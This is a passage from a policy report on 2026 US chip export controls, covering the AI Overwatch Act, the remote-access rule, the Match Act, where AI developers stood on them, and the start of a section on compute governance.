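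Fleet Intelligence shows that location checks are feasible for a cooperative customer with recent Nvidia chips. It doesn't show whether they would work against an owner who wants to cheat, which is harder to establish. The association also represents AMD, Intel and others, which would have to build or buy their own systems if they chose tracking over audits.

Nvidia's decision to make location checks a condition of sale did more to weaken the commercial objection. If compulsory checks would drive foreign buyers away, Nvidia took that risk voluntarily, when its customers had few alternatives. It may reasonably prefer a sales condition to a law, since it can change or drop the condition when demand weakens and Huawei has chips to spare. That flexibility is a reason for Congress to write the requirement into the statute.

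## The AI Overwatch Act, the remote-access rule and the 2026 defence bill

Chinese companies can get American computing power without smuggling by buying chips under a licence, as ByteDance and Tencent did with the H200, or by renting chips located in another country over the internet, which regulators call remote access. Lawmakers wrote the AI Overwatch Act mainly to limit licensed sales. BIS limited rentals in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. By 4 December negotiators had added the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the Match Act.

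### What the AI Overwatch Act would change

Mast introduced the bill in the House in December 2025, the same month Trump allowed H200 sales to China. Banks and Warren introduced a Senate version, the *AI OVERWATCH Act*, on 30 April 2026. The original bill applied to exports to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*.

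The bill has two performance thresholds. A chip above the lower one needs a licence, and Commerce has to notify Congress before granting it. For a fixed period, Commerce can't license any chip above the higher one.

According to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation, the lower threshold in Mast's original text covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and weaker chips with a high enough performance density, memory bandwidth or link speed. Apart from the exception for chips not meant for data centres, these tests closely match those in the first draft of the GAIN AI Act. Both sets of tests cover the H20 because of its fast memory.

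Mast added the higher threshold in committee. It blocks sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips but not the H200, so it must be above the H200's TPP of 15,800 and no higher than the B200's 36,000. Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said in January that it would stop Blackwell sales for at least two years. Eastland, describing the final package in December, said at least 18 months. If the 18 months start when the president signs, and he signs in late December 2026, the ban would last until about June 2028, when Blackwell will be more than three years old.

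If BIS wanted to license 10,000 H200s for ByteDance, it would send the proposed licence to Congress and wait 30 days. If Congress did nothing, BIS could issue the licence. Both chambers would have to pass a joint resolution of disapproval to stop the sale, and the president could veto it. Since the president's administration would have proposed the licence, opponents would probably need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

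FDD Action points out that Congress has reviewed arms sales this way since 1976. It has never blocked one by such a resolution. In 2019 both chambers voted against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* therefore makes the review sound stronger than it is. More likely, opponents of a sale would learn about it a month in advance and could make it embarrassing.

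Other parts of the bill would take effect with no further vote. Mast's original text ended existing licences for the listed countries and required Commerce to refuse new ones until 14 days after the government sent Congress a national security strategy on advanced chips. The Senate version has similar provisions, according to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*. The government could write the strategy quickly if it wanted to resume sales, but every buyer would have to apply again. These provisions would cost Nvidia little in December 2026, because it had already stopped shipping H200s to China.

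According to FDD Action, the bill would also have Commerce speed up exports to allies for trusted American companies. This provision resembles the exemption that made the GAIN AI Act attractive to Microsoft and Amazon.

### The 42–2 vote and the campaign against the bill

On 21 January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2. The two opponents, Republicans Andy Barr and Rich McCormick, did not explain their votes at the meeting, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. A third Republican, Darrell Issa, voted present. He thought the bill would turn Congress into a regulator, a job he said it does badly, and he wanted the review moved to the start of the licensing process so it would not delay production.

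David Sacks had attacked the bill the week before. He shared a social media post that said it would limit the president's ability to control chip exports and tied it to "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff, and he commented "Correct." The claim about presidential power is accurate, since the bill is meant to limit the president's discretion. The claim about the bill's origins is weak, because Mast is a Republican chairman and fifteen other Republicans had co-sponsored it. Mast replied that Sacks was free to advise Trump to sell H200s, but that he himself advised against it.

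Conservative influencers joined in, according to Lawfare, a legal and national security website. Huizenga claimed that much of the hostility came from people "literally being paid" to express it, but he gave no evidence in Roll Call's account, and his claim does not show that Nvidia paid anyone. There is firmer reporting of Nvidia's own lobbying on remote access. The Information reported in November that Nvidia had been one of the strongest voices in Washington against curbs on Chinese firms' use of data centres abroad, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

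The administration had been divided from the start. In January, while Sacks was criticising the bill, Mast said his revised text drew partly on "technical assistance" from the Trump administration. After the November elections, Mast disclosed that the White House had added provisions on Chinese access to American chips through overseas data centres. Eastland reported that Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backed these provisions.

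The White House may have moved for several reasons. Trump had repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the bar wrote his own policy into law. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a July release from Sen. Jim Banks's office, had presented it in those terms. Beijing had also refused most H200s, which left the White House with fewer sales to protect. But Trump had not endorsed the bill, and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reported that on 16 November he still said selling weaker chips "is a good thing, not a bad thing".

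### How the remote-access rule works

Since October 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send an advanced chip to any country if it is "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS had not said that this covered renting. Its general advice on cloud computing, quoted by WilmerHale, was that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a Blackwell chip could therefore pay a Malaysian data centre to run its work on one. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand afterwards regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips.

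Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 embargoed countries, including China. The rule treats companies based elsewhere the same way if their ultimate parent is in one of these places. BIS reviews applications case by case.

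The limit on these rentals is 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H200s, 333 B200s or 85 Rubin chips. A rack of 72 Rubin chips comes to about 10 million TPP, so one rack is under the limit but two exceed it.

An exporter can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. It must find out how the data centre checks its customers and whether embargoed companies own or control any of them. If the data centre won't answer, BIS will presume that the exporter knew, according to Holland & Knight.

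The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. A data centre that starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit needs a licence, even if nobody needed one when the chips arrived.

### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant

A Malaysian company might, for example, own 3,000 H200s (15,800 TPP each) in a data centre in Johor and rent them to a tenant headquartered in Shanghai that trains AI models.

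| What the tenant rents | Computing power | Licence needed for the rental? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chips in Johor | 7.9 million TPP | No |
| 1,000 chips in Johor | 15.8 million TPP | Yes |
| 500 in Johor and 500 at a second site, linked to work as one | 15.8 million TPP | Yes |
| 500 in Johor and 500 at an unconnected site | 7.9 million TPP at each | No |
| None directly; a Singapore company rents 1,000 and trains a model for it | 15.8 million TPP | Yes |
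| 1,000 chips, used only to recommend videos or products | 15.8 million TPP | No, but someone must file an online report |

The table assumes that the data centre has no other customers from embargoed countries, because the limit appears to apply to all such customers combined. If the Shanghai company was already renting 1,000 chips before 19 November, the Malaysian company has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that depends on buying more Nvidia chips.

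If the Malaysian company wants to expand, anyone sending it advanced chips now needs a licence, even if it has no Chinese customers, because Malaysia is on BIS's high-risk list. Shipments to an American company's data centre in Malaysia would not need that licence if the exporter files reports, although the limit on Chinese tenants would still apply. Rudometkin, the reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

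BIS now also says that if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, the chips were "for" that company, and that exporters have needed a licence in such cases since 2023. If the Shanghai company had rented 1,600 of the 3,000 chips in 2025, the seller might have to report itself for a sale it didn't know was a breach. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions "significant but contestable". According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*, Nvidia had told operators in early November that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Measured in chips, that condition would have let Chinese tenants use up to 1,470 of the 3,000, almost twice what the rule allows without a licence.

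The limit is tight for the largest models and much looser for others. A cluster of 12 million TPP working at 40 per cent of its peak speed would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the old diffusion rule. But DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H200. A cluster of 760 such chips could repeat that run in about five months. The limit restricts running a finished model even less, because a company can spread the work over many unconnected sites and stay below 12 million TPP at each.

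### Why Nvidia endorsed the rule

Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Two weeks after BIS released the rule, Nvidia announced that it was applying it worldwide and that it supported efforts in Congress to give it "statutory authorization". Applying the rule worldwide adds little, since the limit on Chinese tenants already applies in every country and Nvidia has to obey it, but the support for legislation was a change in position.

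BIS needs the Remote Access Security Act more than Nvidia does. The bill, which BIS had backed, would let Commerce require licences for remote use of controlled chips when that use could seriously endanger national security. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it lacked this power without a new law. The House has passed the bill. Until it or something like it becomes law, BIS is regulating rentals under a broader reading of a 2018 act than it used before, and a court or a later administration could return to the narrower one.

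Nvidia did not explain why it wanted the rental limit written into law when it had avoided endorsing a law on location checks. One difference is that the rental limit affects only data centres with Chinese customers and requires no change to the chip. A location check affects every foreign buyer, including a hospital in Brazil, and revives the argument about backdoors that Beijing used against the H20. Nvidia also has more orders than it can fill, so a chip that a Malaysian operator can't buy will go to someone else.

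This explanation doesn't fit the earlier lobbying, however. Nvidia fought remote-access limits, which threatened real sales to data centres built for Chinese tenants. The timing explains its change of position better. Nvidia issued its statement, which also contained the Fleet Intelligence requirement, the day before Huang's interview with House members. It had resisted both kinds of control while it had a chance of winning, then accepted both within two weeks.

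Nvidia's position on the AI Overwatch Act is less clear. The company said that it trusted Congress and the administration to decide which chips could go to countries of concern "and in what quantities", and to adapt the limits as technology advances. The reference to quantities suggests that Nvidia expects some sales to continue. A ban that nobody can lift for 18 months would leave no room for those sales, but Nvidia did not object to one.

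### The Match Act

Chip equipment makers had a parallel fight over export controls on their machines. The United States already restricts what American toolmakers can sell to China. Rocco explains in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, that supporters of the Match Act want the same limits to apply to foreign suppliers, so that China can't buy from them what it can't buy from American companies. Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, sponsors the bill in the Senate.

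Under the bill, US officials would first negotiate with key allies over their controls. The administration would then have to impose American controls on foreign companies, whatever the allies had decided. ASML, which expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China, and Tokyo Electron have the most to lose. The bill would remove an advantage that foreign rivals have in China over Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, but any wider controls would also reduce these three companies' sales.

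The main concession was on servicing. ASML's printing machines, called scanners, need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a ban on servicing would gradually reduce the output of factories that bought their machines legally years ago. An earlier version would have stopped ASML's staff from repairing restricted scanners already in China. In the version that reached the defence bill, ASML would need American permission to service each restricted tool. Eastland called this a small win for the equipment makers. Its value depends on how BIS treats the applications. A presumption of denial would be almost as restrictive as the ban, while case-by-case review could keep most of the machines running.

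Nvidia's interests here conflict with ASML's. Huang's case for selling to China assumes that Huawei can fill the gap Nvidia would leave, and Huawei's output depends on factories equipped with foreign tools. If the Match Act works, Chinese factories will make fewer chips, which will weaken Huang's case but also leave Nvidia with a weaker competitor.

### From the committees to the final defence bill

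The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three bills by mid-July 2026, according to a press report reposted by Sen. Jim Banks's office (2026). News came that week that the Senate's managers would add all three to their package of changes to the defence bill. The House then passed a defence bill without comparable chip provisions. The Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its version by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). On 23 November, the ban on exporting the most powerful chips was still only in a proposed Senate amendment, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). The GAIN AI Act got further in the Senate in 2025 but still failed.

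Before negotiators finished, the Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker on 3 January, said he would work to keep the chip provisions in the final bill. If the outgoing Republican majority had dropped them, it would only have postponed the question to a Congress more likely to pass them. The Huang scandal also gave the bills' sponsors a reason to demand immediate action. Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, cited Huang's reinstatement on 23 November as a reason for Congress to act.

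The televised hearing of 3 December probably mattered less than its publicity suggests. Scott approved the three bills shortly before he opened it, so nothing Huang said there can have persuaded him. The closed interviews with Huang on 1 December and Teter on 2 December were early enough to have influenced him, but no public account connects them to his decision.

As of 4 December 2026, the leaders of both chambers and Scott had agreed to include all three bills. People close to the talks told Eastland that the changes to them were minimal. Negotiators expected to release the text within days. Neither chamber had voted on it, and Trump had not said he would sign it.

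On 3 December Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65 per cent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told the programme that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending. Trump did veto a defence bill in December 2020, over unrelated provisions, but Congress overrode him. If Congress doesn't finish before the new members take their seats on 3 January, all three bills will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

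## Where the AI developers stood

Companies that train the most capable AI models buy Nvidia's chips and compete with Chinese companies that want the same chips. This gives them a commercial reason to favour the controls that Nvidia opposes, but only some have supported them openly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has supported all the main proposals since early 2025. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked for strict controls on China in March 2025, then said less and less about them until November 2026, when it reportedly told lawmakers that it wanted tighter controls. Google, Meta and xAI have mostly kept out of the argument.

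### What Anthropic asked for in 2025

In March 2025, while the White House was collecting suggestions for its AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) urged it to strengthen national security both while companies were developing very powerful AI and afterwards. Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025) reported that Anthropic wanted the government to close the "loophole" that let Nvidia sell the H20 to China without a licence. The Trump administration closed it a month later. Anthropic also wanted countries to sign agreements against smuggling before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* noted that Anthropic's position put it at odds with Microsoft and Nvidia.

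Anthropic's fullest statement is Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated 29 April, two weeks before the administration dropped the diffusion rule. The company "strongly supports" the rule, it wrote, and it asked officials to keep it in force while they made any changes, because Chinese companies would use a pause to stockpile chips. It had three main requests:

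- let middle-tier countries with secure data centres buy more chips if their governments signed agreements against smuggling
- lower the limit of 1,700 H100s on small orders that needed no licence
- give BIS more money for enforcement

The first request would have loosened the caps for countries such as Poland and Switzerland, whose treatment critics of the rule had complained about. Anthropic explained the second the next day in a blog post, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), saying that a smuggler could place repeated orders just under the limit, each worth about $40 million, and never face a review.

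The case for the rule rested mostly on computing power. Anthropic cited an Epoch AI analysis which found that since late 2021 American developers had increased the computing power behind their largest models about fivefold each year, and Chinese developers only threefold. At those rates, the gap between them would grow over three years by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{5}{3}\right)^3 \approx 4.6$$

Anthropic also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had called the chip embargo his company's main constraint and said that Chinese developers needed two to four times as much computing power as American ones to get the same result.

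DeepSeek was an awkward example for Anthropic, since its models had just come close to the best American ones. Anthropic attributed this to chips that DeepSeek had obtained before the controls took effect. DeepSeek did obtain its 10,000 A100s before then, but it trained its V3 model on H800s, which the first controls did not cover. This is evidence that BIS set the first limits badly, which helps Anthropic's case for stricter ones, but it doesn't show that the early controls worked.

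Anthropic wrote that a shortage of chips was limiting American developers, and that there was not enough equipment to build data centres both at home and abroad, so caps on foreign buyers would push construction to the United States. It presented this as a way to avoid repeating the loss of the solar panel and battery industries to China. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the caps, because it rents computing power in the American market and would have been one of the first to benefit.

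In July 2025, days after Nvidia said that H20 sales would resume, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of the White House's plan but called strict export controls a "crucial" next step. Anthropic backed the GAIN AI Act that autumn.

### Baby bumps and live lobsters

In its comment and its blog post on the diffusion rule, Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed graphics chips alongside live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson responded within days that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in this way (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*). Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" and said that China had half the world's AI researchers.

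The incidents had happened, as Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia claims, Chinese smugglers have used live lobsters* pointed out, but they were poor evidence of AI chip smuggling. The article that Anthropic cited for the baby bump describes a woman carrying more than 200 Intel processors for ordinary PCs, which the AI chip controls do not cover. Anthropic's example of a "major smuggling operation" involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each. An H100 cost roughly $23,500 by Anthropic's own figures, so companies were not training large AI models on the smuggled chips.

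Nvidia was right that nobody smuggles server racks under their clothes, but its reply did not address the more important route, shell companies in third countries, which Anthropic had described in the same documents. Anthropic cited a Singapore case involving $390 million of servers. In the Supermicro case, $510 million of servers allegedly went to China during the same weeks that Nvidia and Anthropic were arguing about smuggling methods.

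Anthropic answered Nvidia's charge of manipulation by saying that national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company". This did not refute the charge, because a company can profit from a policy that is also good for the country. But the charge did not show that Anthropic was wrong, and Nvidia had just as much to gain from the rule's repeal.

### Why Anthropic left its trade association

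At the Aspen Security Forum on 15 July 2026, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead over China in the most advanced models at six to nine months. He said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). He also said Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that helped Chinese companies do this.

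If those figures are right, distillation cut American developers' lead by about half. That complicates the case for chip controls, because copying a model takes much less computing power than developing one. Chip controls could be working as intended while the lead still shrinks. Chhabra (2025) had made a related point in Senate testimony the previous December, saying that Chinese laboratories used distillation to "compensate for their deficit in compute". But nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the estimate of what the lead would otherwise have been, and a company whose models are being copied has a strong incentive to give a high estimate of the loss.

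Anthropic supported the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. On 3 September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council, to which Anthropic belonged, wrote to the House and Senate Armed Services committees asking them to remove all three from the defence bill, and it called the AI Overwatch Act's 18 months "an eternity". Anthropic then left the council. Curi (2026) first reported the departure on 8 September in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*.

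The council said that Anthropic had left because of the "broad consensus position" of its members, who include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. That overstated their agreement. OpenAI had been considering the bills for months and would reportedly support tighter controls that November. A trade association can speak for members that are undecided or would rather not be quoted, and readers can't tell from the council's letter which members were which.

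### OpenAI's changing position

OpenAI's record is harder to follow, and much of it comes from anonymous sources. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) reports that in March 2025 the company told the administration it supported keeping China under "strict export controls". In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded less convinced. He told CNBC that the United States was underestimating China's progress, that China could probably build capacity for running models faster, and that the contest had many other layers. Windows Central (2025) took this to mean that he did not see export controls as the solution.

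That October OpenAI asked the White House to loosen some export rules for AI safety testing. In its proposed federal framework of June 2026, the company called on the government in a single line to "strengthen export controls" and did not mention China.

Politico reported on 20 October 2026 that OpenAI had stopped pressing for limits on chip sales to China. Supporters of the three bills had counted on its help in the weeks after the elections. "Silence is doing Nvidia's work for it," a congressional aide told Politico. A lobbyist said OpenAI saw no appetite for challenging the president. Another explanation was financial. Nvidia had completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of an Ohio data centre that OpenAI will lease, where Nvidia will be the only chip supplier.

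Some OpenAI staff were unsure of the company's position. In a company chat channel, Noam Brown, a senior researcher, posted a link to a news story about the change and asked, "What is our policy on chip exports?", according to The Information's *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy*.

On 12 November, three weeks after Politico's story, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had privately told lawmakers it supported tighter controls on China's access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China* connected this with a policy blueprint for large data-centre sites, in which OpenAI publicly supported stronger controls on both. This position matches the aims of the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, but it does not show what OpenAI thinks of the location checks in the Chip Security Act.

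Jensen Huang resigned the same day, but Bloomberg's sources said that OpenAI had been weighing the measures for months, so its move may not have been a response to Nvidia's weakness. Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China* did quote an analyst who saw a clear increase in momentum for the bills after the scandal. The political risk had also fallen by then, since the Democrats had won both chambers and the White House was helping to write parts of the AI Overwatch Act. A company that had kept quiet to avoid a quarrel with Trump now had less reason to do so.

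### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The press accounts that describe Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions on the three bills give none for Google, Meta or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The closest evidence of a position is Google's membership of the Information Technology Industry Council, but OpenAI's example shows that membership is weak evidence of a company's own view. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, lobbied in Washington in July 2026 about an independent body to vet AI models, not about chips.

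Microsoft opposed the diffusion rule's caps and later backed the GAIN AI Act. In November 2026 The Information reported that Microsoft was close to a $500 million deal that could let ByteDance use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. According to CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance*, OpenAI bars most Chinese companies from its models, but Microsoft has the right to sell them and does not apply the same restriction. Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, accused American companies of "playing both sides". Microsoft said that it follows the law and does not discuss negotiations with customers.

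Chip controls may even help Microsoft with such deals, because a Chinese company that can't get enough chips to run its own models has more reason to pay for someone else's.

### How well commercial interest predicts position

In the table, "none found" means only that coverage of these disputes included no public position from the company. The company may have lobbied privately.

| Company | What it sells | What the measures would cost or gain it | Diffusion rule | GAIN AI Act | The three bills of 2026 |
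|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | Fewer buyers, above all in China; the Match Act would also weaken Huawei | Opposed | Opposed | Fighting them in October; did not object to AI Overwatch on 30 November; none found on Match |
| Anthropic | Access to closed models | More chips for American buyers, weaker Chinese rivals | Supported, with changes | Supported | Supports all three |
| OpenAI | Mainly access to closed models | The same gains, but Nvidia is a major investor and supplier | None found; backed strict controls on China | None found | Reported private support in November for tighter chip and equipment controls; none found on location checks |
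| Microsoft | Cloud computing and software | First claim on chips; less freedom to build abroad and serve Chinese customers | Opposed the caps | Supported | None found |
| Amazon | Cloud computing, online retail | Much the same as Microsoft | None found | Supported | None found |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing, its own models | Weaker Chinese rivals; scarce Nvidia chips matter less because it designs its own | None found | None found | None found; its trade association opposes all three |
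| Meta | Advertising | More chips, weaker Chinese rivals | None found | None found | None found |
| xAI | Access to its Grok models | More chips, weaker Chinese rivals | None found | None found | None found |

Interest predicts the sellers' positions well. Nvidia opposed whatever would cost it customers. Microsoft opposed the measure that limited its foreign data centres and supported the one that gave it priority. Anthropic's positions also fit its interest, although the benefit from extra chips is probably small. Suppose Nvidia had sold the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong to American companies instead, at the $27,000 each that Chinese buyers were quoted. They would have been worth

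$$600{,}000 \times \$27{,}000 = \$16.2 \text{ billion}$$

or about 4 per cent of a year's data-centre sales at Nvidia's latest rate. Anthropic would have had to share them with every other American buyer.

A developer has more to gain from weakening its Chinese rivals than a chipmaker does. The Institute for Progress estimated in October that Chinese companies got 24 per cent of their AI computing power by renting chips in other countries, a practice that BIS's November rule restricts. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* noted that American companies could end up with the chips that Chinese tenants give up.

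OpenAI's position is the hardest to explain. It sells much the same product as Anthropic to many of the same customers, yet the two took different positions for more than a year. Nvidia's money alone doesn't explain the difference, because Nvidia also announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic kept supporting bills that Nvidia opposed. Anthropic may have felt freer to do so because it runs much of its work on chips that Amazon and Google designed. That could explain the difference in 2025 and most of 2026, but not why OpenAI changed its mind in November 2026, when its deals with Nvidia were still in place.

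At first sight, commercial interest doesn't explain the positions of Meta and xAI either. Both buy scarce chips and compete with Chinese models, so they have the same reasons as Anthropic to support the bills, but they have said nothing. They could plausibly be leaving the lobbying to Anthropic, since they would get the benefits of the bills either way without annoying their main supplier. But then interest can explain support and silence equally well, so it is much more useful for predicting what a company won't say than whether it will speak up.

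Anthropic has also backed measures that have some drawbacks for the company itself. In April 2025 it asked for export restrictions on certain model weights, which are its own main asset. That was a small concession for a company that doesn't publish its weights and fears their theft. Supporting the Match Act is riskier. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, warned that China could retaliate by restricting rare earths and magnets, on which many American industries depend. Anthropic continued to support export controls on chips even after the government briefly imposed export controls on the company itself in 2026, which forced it to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for a time.

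### The charge that safety is an excuse

Nvidia's 2025 accusation resurfaced in July 2026, this time about models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, had released Kimi K3, which rivalled the products of Anthropic and OpenAI. The model was open-weight, so anyone could download and adapt it. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had distilled American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Technology companies began to fear a ban on open models.

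On 24 July dozens of them, including Huang and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict such models. OpenAI backed the letter, but Anthropic did not. Shepard and Eastland reported for Bloomberg that David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser, was among those who said Anthropic was lobbying to hamper Chinese competitors that threatened the business of selling closed models.

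Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a blog post on 27 July that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He had not signed the letter because he disagreed with its claim that open models make it easier to develop safeguards. In his view, open models carry a greater risk of cyber and biological attacks because developers can't easily limit them or monitor their use after release. He asked instead for strong chip controls, action against distillation, and mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models.

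Competition from cheap Chinese models is unlikely to be why Anthropic first wanted chip controls, though it may have given the company another reason to press for them. Amodei argued for limiting adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, three months before DeepSeek's cheap and capable models alarmed the industry. The timing of the big American laboratories' warnings about risk still seems to favour their accusers. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) observed that the warnings came just as cheaper Chinese models were eroding the laboratories' commercial edge.

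Amodei asked for chip controls, which restrict only Anthropic's foreign competitors, and a crackdown on distillation, which would directly protect Anthropic's products. The mandatory tests he asked for would apply to Anthropic too, but they could be harder for open models to pass, because testers would have to assume that users can remove the safeguards. Some open models might never be released as a result. Amodei may not want a ban, as he says, but Sacks could still be right that the policy would hold back some cheaper competitors.

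The accusers also had commercial interests. Companies that download an open model need chips to run it, so Nvidia gains when such models spread, whichever country they come from. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Huang had praised "excellent" Chinese models and told American companies not to be afraid of using them. A group of American start-ups also opposed restrictions, because many of them had built products on those models. In the same weeks, an OpenAI executive warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, and then OpenAI joined the letter defending open models. If every closed-model company simply wanted to suppress open models, OpenAI would probably have stayed off the letter, as Anthropic did.

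China's shortage of chips in 2026 suggests that chips sold there add to Chinese computing power, regardless of who makes the argument. The charge of self-interest matters more for claims that outsiders can't check, such as Chhabra's estimate of the lead lost to distillation.

### The reasons the developers give

Anthropic and OpenAI have given three kinds of reason for chip controls, and each would justify a somewhat different policy.

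Most of Anthropic's argument in 2025 was about American advantage. The company expected "powerful AI", systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and wrote that the first nation to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage. On this view, the main concern is China's total computing power over the next few years. A chip for a video app is almost as harmful to the United States as a chip for a weapons laboratory, because either could be used to train AI. The argument depends heavily on the forecast. If such systems are 15 years away, China has time to build its own chip industry, and Huang's concern about who supplies the world's software becomes more important.

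Military risk is a narrower reason for export controls. Anthropic wrote that the United States must stop its rivals from turning these technologies into weapons, and proposed that countries at high risk of smuggling should have to stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. On its own, military risk would justify strict checks on buyers more readily than a ban on a whole country, unless officials can't tell military buyers from civilian ones. Anthropic also mentioned biological weapons. Its Claude 3.7 Sonnet had given better advice on key steps towards making them than earlier models had, though a footnote added that it still made several critical errors, which limited how much it could help. Anyone with access to a capable model, including an American one, could pose that danger, so chip controls deal with only part of it.

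The third reason, time to make AI safe, appears most clearly in OpenAI's November 2026 blueprint. OpenAI argued that an American advantage in chips would let American developers "pace" the most advanced AI responsibly. By Kasanmascheff's account, it also expected the lead to give Washington and friendly governments more time to tighten safety rules, improve supervision and work together. Anthropic, though better known for its concern with safety, did not make this argument in its April 2025 comment.

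Only this last reason requires anything of the developers themselves, because a lead gives more time for safety only if the leading companies are willing to slow down. In the same blueprint, OpenAI called for more American AI infrastructure to keep up with China's investment. The two requests are compatible if the new data centres mostly run finished models, but much less so if they are used to train the next models sooner.

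## What the disputes mean for governing catastrophic AI risk through compute

OpenAI's argument that a lead in chips gives developers time to be careful draws on an older idea, compute governance, which means using control over computing power to observe, limit or direct AI development. Nvidia and its critics have argued mostly about China, but researchers in compute governance care about the same chips, sales records and location checks because they want governments to be able to find out who is training the most dangerous models and to slow or stop that training if necessary.

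### The argument in four steps

The case goes roughly like this:

1. The most dangerous AI systems take very large amounts of computing power to train.
2. That power comes from specialised chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
3. Chips are physical objects, so governments can count them and check on them.
4. Governments can therefore set rules for the largest training runs and catch those who break them.

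Shavit worked out how inspectors could check data centres for forbidden training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued more generally in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can detect, measure and withhold computing power, and that its supply chain is very concentrated.

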